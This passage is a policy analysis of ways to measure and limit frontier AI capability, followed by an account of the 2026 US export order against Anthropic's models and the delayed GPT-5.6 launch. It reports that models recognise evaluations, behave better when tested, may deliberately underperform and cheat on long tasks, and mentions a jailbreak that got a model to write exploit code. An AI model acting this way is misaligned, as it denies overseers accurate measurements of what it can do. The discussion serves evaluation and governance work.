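| Dangerous-capability tests | Only after training | Yes | Not if the model recognises the test | Yes, by writing new tests |
| Perplexity | Yes, after the first stage of training | Loosely | Not without auditors | Yes, but the right figure is a guess |
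| Task time horizon | Only after training | For some harms | Partly | Only with ever longer tasks |

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. A common estimate multiplies the model's parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text, and then by six. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens:

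6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

This total is just over the 10²⁵ operations at which European law presumes a systemic risk, and well under California's threshold of 10²⁶. The developer chooses both of the figures used to calculate the total in advance, so a regulator could know it before training began. A run of this size is also hard to hide.

A fixed compute threshold allows more capable models every year, because the same amount of compute produces more ability. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a model that took 10²⁶ operations with 2019 methods would take about 2.3 × 10²⁴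 with 2025 methods, which is below both legal thresholds.

Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of California's threshold, so the exact figures may not hold for frontier models. But the direction of the trend is hardly in doubt. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) estimated that the cost of a given level of intelligence had been falling about 40-fold a year, though cheaper chips probably explain part of the fall.

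Reinforcement learning weakens a compute threshold further. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then have it attempt tasks, such as programming problems, and adjust it to favour whatever succeeded. A law can count the operations in this second stage, but an operation there may add much more skill than one in pretraining. A developer can also let the finished model work longer on each answer, which uses no training compute.

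An outdated threshold does limited damage when it only decides who must file reports, as in Europe and California. If it were a ceiling, it could stop a company from training a large model with no special ability to do anything dangerous, while still allowing a smaller, better-trained hacking model.

### Dangerous-capability tests

A regulator could instead test for the harm directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, describes such a test for biological weapons. Testers ask novices to simulate the main steps in an attack, with and without a model's help, and compare how often they succeed. If 5 of 50 novices succeeded alone and 20 of 50 with the model, the model would have raised the success rate from 10 to 40 percent. Some developers specify in advance which abilities would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards.

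A test result follows the harm more closely than any other candidate, but it is only a lower bound on what the model can do, since a user with more time or a better technique may get more out of it. A camera's GSD, by contrast, is an upper bound, because the camera can never show more detail than its optics allow.

The model may also recognise the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI systems typically recognise when they are being tested, and that they can and do behave better when they are. This mainly undermines tests of how a model will behave, but METR adds that capable models may also deliberately underperform on other evaluations. A model that did so on a hacking test would be like a satellite whose camera produced blurred images only during inspections. METR has improved its automated monitors for detecting deliberate underperformance.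 It is also considering simulations realistic enough to fool the model, but doesn't know whether anyone can build them.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. *MMLU*, once a standard exam for language models, appeared in 2020, when GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent, and a licence that capped models at 95 percent would never have restricted any developer.

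A regulator can replace an old test with a harder one, but it must keep doing so. Companies and governments have already made commitments that depend on the results. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, warned in a call for proposals that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role people expected of them.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. For each token in the text, researchers note the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of *N* tokens:

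log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its log-perplexity is 1.04 and its perplexity is 2.83, so its uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A better model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/2 has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

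In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's scores, measured on a sample of the company's code. According to a summary by overfeed.news (*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to about 47 percent for the model at 0.76.

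An official who knows that an image has a GSD of half a metre knows roughly what a buyer will see. Pachocki, by contrast, expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 on the AI capability scale but doesn't know which. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on that scale.

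### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

OpenAI turned the idea into a proposal on 30 November 2026, when *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the post leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

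The proposal is stricter than the old resolution limits in one way. GeoEye-1's owner could sell its sharpest images to the US government. A perplexity limit would apply to training, so the company would not have the stronger model even for its own research.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan called perplexity an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, perplexity misses gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift it by changing their training data or the test format, and a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

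Kaplan compared the losses (another name for log-perplexity) with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This index puts many benchmarks on one scale of difficulty, so that a model needs to take only some of them, as the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes. His figures for four OpenAI models show how much perplexity leaves out:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
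|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A capability limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Processing a satellite image after it is taken cannot improve it to the same degree.

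### Gaming the score

A company could deliberately worsen its model's perplexity score without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical, highly capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite.

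In a version that would be harder to notice, a developer could train a model with a log-perplexity of 0.76 to give one in every hundred correct tokens a probability of only one in a million. Each of those tokens would add 13.8 to the sum, raising the average to about 0.89. By this measure, the model that produced groundbreaking mathematics would be barely better than GPT-4.

Even an honest developer can change a model's average loss per token by changing how it divides text into tokens. If the model's total loss on a passage is 200, its average is 0.8 when the passage is divided into 250 tokens and 1.0 when it is divided into 200. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's chart does not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

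Larsen and colleagues want independent auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to give the model extra training that would bring out any hidden ability. They think an outside body could easily build one test text for all companies, which would also make the companies' scores comparable. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of their curves but not the values. Auditors would find it harder to decide what counts as cheating, because a company might adopt a new training method that works better and find that it also makes the perplexity score worse.

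### What falling loss does and doesn't reveal

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR researchers Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used OpenAI's figures for 13 models to estimate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. A model at 0.76 would have taken nearly three years to reach a limit of 0.70 at the old pace, but would take less than five months at the new one.

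Others doubt that the change is as dramatic as it looks. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. If gw is right, the pace may slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog of research, and a regulator who extrapolated the new trend far ahead would set the wrong limit.

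Broad capability scores did not speed up in the same way, which is a bigger problem for anyone proposing a limit. To explain the gap, METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use the tokens they write while working. Techkoll, a Swedish news site, describes this as a hypothesis in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). OpenAI's perplexity scores had barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Perplexity has since dropped quickly without a matching jump in capability.

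A perplexity limit would still slow development somewhat. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's index rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured perplexity on web pages instead of code, which answers one objection to OpenAI's figures. If closed models behave similarly, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because companies under a cap would move money and staff into reinforcement learning.

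Companies could also keep discovering better pretraining methods and save them for later. Larsen and colleagues warn that thieves could steal these methods, or that a company could apply them all at once when the limit ended. They would prefer to restrict the research as well, but still support a perplexity cap if a reasonable outside party supervised it. The cap seems right as a temporary brake on companies that want to cooperate, but it is much less suitable as a permanent legal limit on a company looking for a way around it.

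### Task time horizon

METR's best-known measure, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, compares AI models with people. METR's researchers time human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the tasks to a model. They fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50 percent time horizon is the human completion time at which that chance is 50 percent. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can run.

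The time horizon reflects whatever the model gained from reinforcement learning, and lawmakers can understand it without knowing about logarithms. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the best public model would pass a limit of 40 hours, a normal working week, in about two months.

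The trend in time horizons is better established than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every alternative method. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual human testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour estimate anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. One reason for the uncertainty is that the hardest tasks take people so long. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

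Models can also cheat. On tasks longer than eight hours in METR's earlier set, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of apparent successes illegitimate, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Such cheating makes a model look stronger, so a capability limit would err on the side of safety. But a developer trying to stay under the limit would have an incentive to make its model look weaker.

METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, but ordinary work often has neither. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, he found that the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those in the company data. METR also found that models showed weak judgement when asked to design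 new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A time horizon is a reasonable guide to whether a model could carry out a long cyberattack or do AI research by itself, but a poor guide to biological danger, because a model could give a weapon-maker the one missing piece of advice in a few seconds.

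### Taking out one dangerous skill

A regulator that couldn't find a good single measure of a model's overall capability could limit particular skills instead. It would use compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which skills to limit. Most customers would lose little, just as most buyers of satellite images lose little when a company blurs a naval base but leaves the surrounding farmland sharp.

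Moonshot tried something like this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, which lowered the score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent.

Removing the texts about hacking made Moonshot's new model fail twice as often as it otherwise would have, but the model kept about five-sixths of its gain over its predecessor. Much of the ability remained because of the general programming skill that Moonshot wanted to sell. A programmer who understands software well enough to repair it can often work out how to break it, and the same seems to be true of models. A satellite company, by contrast, can blur a base completely because the fields around it contain no information about what is inside.

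Removal should work better for a skill that depends on rare facts, such as the detailed steps for making a particular pathogen. A model can't easily work those out from ordinary biology textbooks. Even then, a user could supply the missing facts in a question.

A filter on the developer's servers no longer applies once somebody downloads the weights, but a gap in the model's training remains in every copy. A skilled user could train the model on the missing material, but would have to find that material and pay for the work. However, the removal affects every user, so Moonshot would need a second model to give security researchers the full skill. An imaging company that blurs an image, by contrast, keeps the sharp original and can release it to an approved customer.

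### A ceiling that follows the market

A limit on one AI skill could rise automatically to match what is already on sale, as the US limit on the resolution of satellite images of Israel is supposed to do. Under a strict version, no American company could release a model better at hacking than the best one available from outside the regulator's reach. OpenAI made a loosely similar argument in 2025, writing that models at around that year's level of capability should face minimal extra regulation.

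This would be a bad rule for a model's overall capability, because American companies would have to hold back their best models until someone abroad caught up. The satellite industry can tolerate the limit on images of Israel because it covers a tiny part of the Earth. A limit on hacking ability alone, with exceptions for customers who defend important software, would impose a similarly narrow burden.

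But foreign developers would then decide when the ceiling moved. If the best outside model were Kimi K3.1 Pro, the American ceiling on that hacking test would be 81 percent, but it would be 90.5 percent if Moonshot had left the cyberattack material in. A Chinese company's training choices would therefore determine what American companies could sell. An American developer could also raise the ceiling by publishing a strong model's weights, so the rule would reward the one kind of release that nobody can reverse.

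Alternatively, officials could raise the ceiling when safeguards improve, in line with OpenAI's second principle. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the company's proposal as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". He is too harsh on the idea of an adjustable limit, since speed limits and drug doses also change as evidence improves. But his criticism is fair when a limit has no starting figure and no one in charge of it.

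Whoever sets the limit on AI capability must also update it quickly. The Commerce Department's last two reviews of the resolution limit for Israel were 20 months apart. At METR's current doubling time, the length of task that AI models can complete would grow nearly fiftyfold in 20 months. A rule for AI would need a fixed review every few months, or a limit that expired unless officials renewed it.

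Officials would also need evidence that other people could check. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. An AI regulator could demand the full evidence, but a rival or a journalist would have to trust the regulator's interpretation of it. By contrast, Commerce's last study of images of Israel used 12 pictures from commercial sellers, so a sceptic could in principle have bought similar ones and measured them.

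## How the US government restricted AI models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted three frontier models within two weeks, although it had no AI licensing law and had published no limit on what a model may do. It restricted two Anthropic models with an export control order and asked OpenAI to hold back the third.

| | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Export control letter | The same letter | Request from two White House offices |
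| Start | 12 June, three days after release | 12 June, three days after release | 26 June, at launch |
| Who had access | No customers | No customers until 26 June, then listed US organisations | About 20 approved companies |
| End | Controls lifted on 30 June, back on sale on 1 July | Controls lifted on 30 June | Public release on 9 July |

### The executive order of 2 June

Officials began work on a policy after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and kept it from general release because of its hacking ability. A draft executive order in May would have given the government up to 90 days with such a model before other outsiders got it. President Trump signed a version that allowed up to 30 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the two texts by the lobbying firm BGR.

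Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for these models. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model, and the two can choose "trusted partners" to get the model early and use it to protect important systems.

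In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although the law firm King & Spalding describes them as coming before public release. The order sets no maximum for the partner stage, so a developer that went through both stages could wait much longer than a month to sell its model to the public. The order also deals only with hacking, so being unusually good at biology would not by itself bring a model under it.

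Trump's order states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that he could not have created such a requirement anyway without a statute to rely on, and the order cites none. The White House wrote on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, because such overreach "would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

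This disclaimer limits only one section of the order, and a later clause preserves every power that federal departments already have by law. Those powers include the Commerce Department's power over exports, which the department used ten days later.

### Anthropic's two models

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. Anthropic built Fable for the public and made it refuse most requests for help with hacking. Anthropic gave Mythos only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software.

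Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. He ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026). US export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees in California.

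The order applied only to foreigners, so Americans could still legally use both models. But Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. This removed a product that the company said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It is not publicly known whether Lutnick expected the order to have this effect.

He also did not explain in the letter what the danger was. Anthropic said the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found the possible jailbreak, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026). With their method, Fable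 identified flaws in software and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one, according to a Reuters story by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman.

Anthropic objected that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It also argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, nobody could release a frontier model.

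The first objection is in effect the availability test that the Commerce Department applies to satellites. Four House members, two from each party, raised the same point in a letter to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether the department had tested them all by the same standard.

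The objection is sound for the flaws that Amazon's researchers found but weaker for the model as a whole. A jailbreak that unlocks easy hacking tasks might also unlock hard ones, and the public could not buy anything comparable to Mythos without safeguards. Officials may reasonably have worried about uses that the researchers had not tried. However, officials have published no evidence that they tested such uses, and Anthropic said that thousands of hours of testing before the launch had found no jailbreak that worked broadly.

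The administration also faulted Anthropic for not responding seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The House members asked when officials had first contacted Anthropic, and whether they had asked it to fix the problem voluntarily before ordering it to act. The government would have a much better case for the order if Anthropic had already refused such a request.

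### Was the export order lawful?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular item. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers he cited. One, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, from a regulation, allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

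Both powers exist, but the department had never used them this way. Its abandoned export rule of January 2025 covered only a model's weights, which customers of a hosted model never receive. The department had told companies in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June.

Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought the department lacked that power. The bill is not conclusive evidence of this, since Congress sometimes passes a law to settle a doubt. The order's geographic scope is harder to defend, because the intelligence regulation covers particular countries, while Lutnick's order covered every foreigner, including civilians from allied countries such as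 Canada.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for seeing a risk. The firm also says the letter could be read more narrowly, as an attempt to control dangerous outputs rather than a claim of authority over AI models in general.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The House members had asked about this, citing a section of the 2018 Act that requires consultation between departments and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology. Kessler's answer would be right if Commerce can impose an interim control before that process, which is a question for a court.

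In the AI case, the Commerce Secretary made the finding and signed the order himself, whereas in the satellite system Commerce only passes on an order that another secretary has decided to give.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, which used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued in federal court to have the order thrown out as beyond the government's powers. Challengers have few other arguments, because the 2018 Act exempts export controls from the law under which companies usually contest federal decisions. Lutnick lifted the order within three weeks, so there was soon little left for a judge to block.

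### How the models came back

Mythos returned first. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could supply the model, without a licence, to organisations listed in an annex and to their foreign employees, and that Anthropic's own foreign staff could use it too. He cited "significant progress" in talks, which Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* described as intense and daily. He kept the right to change the list at any time. Anthropic described the recipients as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The list is not public, so organisations left off it had no way to learn why.

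Four days later he lifted all the controls. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* attributes this to a single new filter, which blocks the technique that Amazon's researchers had found. The filter sends any request it catches to an older model, Opus 4.8, and Anthropic admitted that this would frustrate some users. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, reviewed the safeguards before he lifted the controls.

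Officials probably required more than the filter before lifting the restrictions. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it wasn't clear which changes or assurances had persuaded them. Lutnick's explanation, quoted by Fortune (2026), was that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. He did not explain what he meant by the word, which AI researchers use for making a model pursue the goals its developers intend.

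According to Thomas and colleagues, he wrote in his final letter that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments". The Decoder lists other promises by the company, including early access for government partners to models with new abilities in security-sensitive areas, and quick warnings about jailbreaks.

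These promises look a lot like licence conditions. Anthropic has to report incidents and let officials examine new models, and it could lose its market if it stops doing so. Unlike a satellite company, which can read its conditions in a published rule, Anthropic negotiated its conditions while its best product was switched off.

The order named only two models, so Anthropic's foreign employees could legally have worked on a stronger, unannounced one. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, called this the "undisclosed-models loophole" and cited reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June. The institute wants future controls to cover any system at least as capable as the developer's best, including unfinished ones. That would close the loophole but could also stop foreign researchers from doing their jobs at American AI companies.

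### OpenAI agrees to wait

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one led by the national cyber director and the other in charge of science and technology policy, cited security concerns and asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. The offices were working on a system for testing new models at the time. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called the request the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

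OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, which took place the next day.

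Nobody has cited a law as the basis for the request. OpenAI complied without an order, as Planet Labs did during the Iran war, and described its participation as voluntary. It accepted the process as the quickest way to a general release, but wrote publicly that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from developers and from the people who defend computer systems.

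It is unclear how free OpenAI was to refuse. Two weeks earlier, Lutnick had shown that he could take a competitor's models off the market in an afternoon, and no company would have wanted to risk the same. But OpenAI may also have wanted the government's goodwill, and the delay harmed it less than the order harmed Anthropic, because nobody had built a business on GPT-5.6 yet, while Anthropic's customers lost a tool they were already using.

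Less is public about this restriction than about the export order. The government has not named the approved companies or said how it chose them. It also has not said what it learned in the 13 days between the preview and the public launch, so outsiders cannot tell whether the wait made anyone safer.

### A licence in practice

The White House says it finished the voluntary framework on 1 August. It did not publish the text, but it invited companies to review it, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were mostly absent from that preview, and that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the framework made public.

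On 1 September the campaign group Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act. The group wants to know what the framework contains, which companies take part and what legal authority it rests on (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In early November the administration was still refusing to release information (The Information, November 2026, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

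Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense because a developer could train a model to do badly on them, but that reason doesn't apply to the rest. Tech Policy Press suggests publishing a rough threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the government will want to see their model.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner asks, among other things, which models the framework covers and whether a company that takes part can still share its models with foreign governments. Conner had made the full argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, the liberal think tank where Conner works. Conner argues that no single step amounted to licensing, but that together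 the steps let the government set the standards, pick the early users and choose the release date, and that after what happened to Anthropic, every later request carries an unspoken threat.

Some on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion the day OpenAI's preview began, and its author had predicted it when Trump signed the order.

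The government answers that taking part is voluntary and that the order rules out licensing. It could add that the export controls addressed one specific risk and ended once Anthropic had dealt with it. On 13 October the White House and several leading companies also published a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, another voluntary document. Londono (2026) welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, as a path towards self-regulation, though one that left other questions unanswered.

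Conner is right about June and July, when two companies had finished models that they wanted to sell to the public and neither could do so until officials agreed. He goes too far in calling the export order a "stark contradiction" of the executive order, which never limited the Commerce Department's other powers. His argument is harder to test for the months since, because outsiders don't have the framework's text and can't tell how much a developer risks by ignoring it.

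The satellite rule also protects companies with a deadline, narrow grounds for refusal and a right of appeal. The AI developers had none of these protections when they faced the government's veto in 2026. The voluntary framework may contain some of them, but the government won't publish it, so a company could hardly enforce them.

The Center for American Progress warns that a president could secretly give his own party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back a competitor of a company in which his family had invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened. It still wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic took a similar position in its statement of 12 June, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process "grounded in technical facts", but that this order did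 not meet that standard.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Months before the export order, the Defense Department pressured Anthropic by threatening its business with the military. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the department refused any restrictions. After contract talks failed, the department declared the company a supply-chain risk in March (Fortune, 2026). The designation prevents contractors from using Anthropic's models in their military work. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress.

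When the case reached a federal appeals court in May, the Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a company that might switch off its product at any time because of "ideological" views about AI safety. Anthropic replied that it cannot control its models once they are deployed. Axios' *AI+ Government* noted that the administration was also trying to work out how to use Mythos at the time.

Courts have ruled both for and against Anthropic. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).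 On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

Neither decision settles whether the government can order a company to withdraw a model. The designation limits what the military and its contractors may buy, and Anthropic could still sell Claude to everyone else. Courts usually give the government more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, so a judge who accepts the Pentagon's reasons for avoiding a supplier might still reject an order to withdraw a model from public use.

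The August ruling would be more useful to a company in that position, which could use it to argue that an order was punishment for something the company had said. Anthropic's history with the administration makes it reasonable to suspect the same of the export order. But officials restricted OpenAI's model in the same month, though they were on much better terms with OpenAI, and they lifted Anthropic's controls within three weeks. Both facts suggest security was at least a large part of the motive.

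The appeals ruling leaves AI companies in an awkward position. The Pentagon persuaded two judges that a developer's influence over its own model is dangerous, but the Commerce Department relied on that influence in June, when it needed Anthropic to shut down two models and then add a filter.

### Whether a model is speech

The August ruling protected Anthropic's own speech, and would have done so whatever the company made. No appeals court has settled whether the First Amendment also protects a model. The answer may be different for the model's weights than for the text it produces.

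The nearest precedents for the weights concern software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals court held by two votes to one that requiring a licence to export encryption source code was a prior restraint on speech. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

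Weights fit that reasoning less well, because nobody can read a trillion numbers the way a programmer reads source code to learn how it works. Researchers do study and share weights, though. The government could also cite *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which an appeals court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but still upheld an order against distributing it because of what the program did. The same argument could apply to a model that writes working cyberattacks. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear.

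Outputs look more like ordinary speech, since people read them. But in 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's words were speech. She let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. Americans who lost access to Fable in June could have made a similar argument, and might have quoted the White House's remark about chilling effects. The government would have answered that its order left Americans free to use the model, and that Anthropic had chosen to cut them off.

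A challenger might win without raising the First Amendment. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic importance, and since 2024 judges have no longer deferred to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Both rules would make it hard for a department to defend using a 2018 export statute to close down a commercial AI service. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the Court's rulings have left the government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

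Vagle advises building free-speech protections into any licensing system for model weights rather than waiting for the courts. A rule like the one for film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* would let officials stop a release for a few days while they prepared evidence for a judge. Lutnick's order of 12 June took effect within hours and applied "until further notice".

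## What an emergency restriction on an AI model would involve

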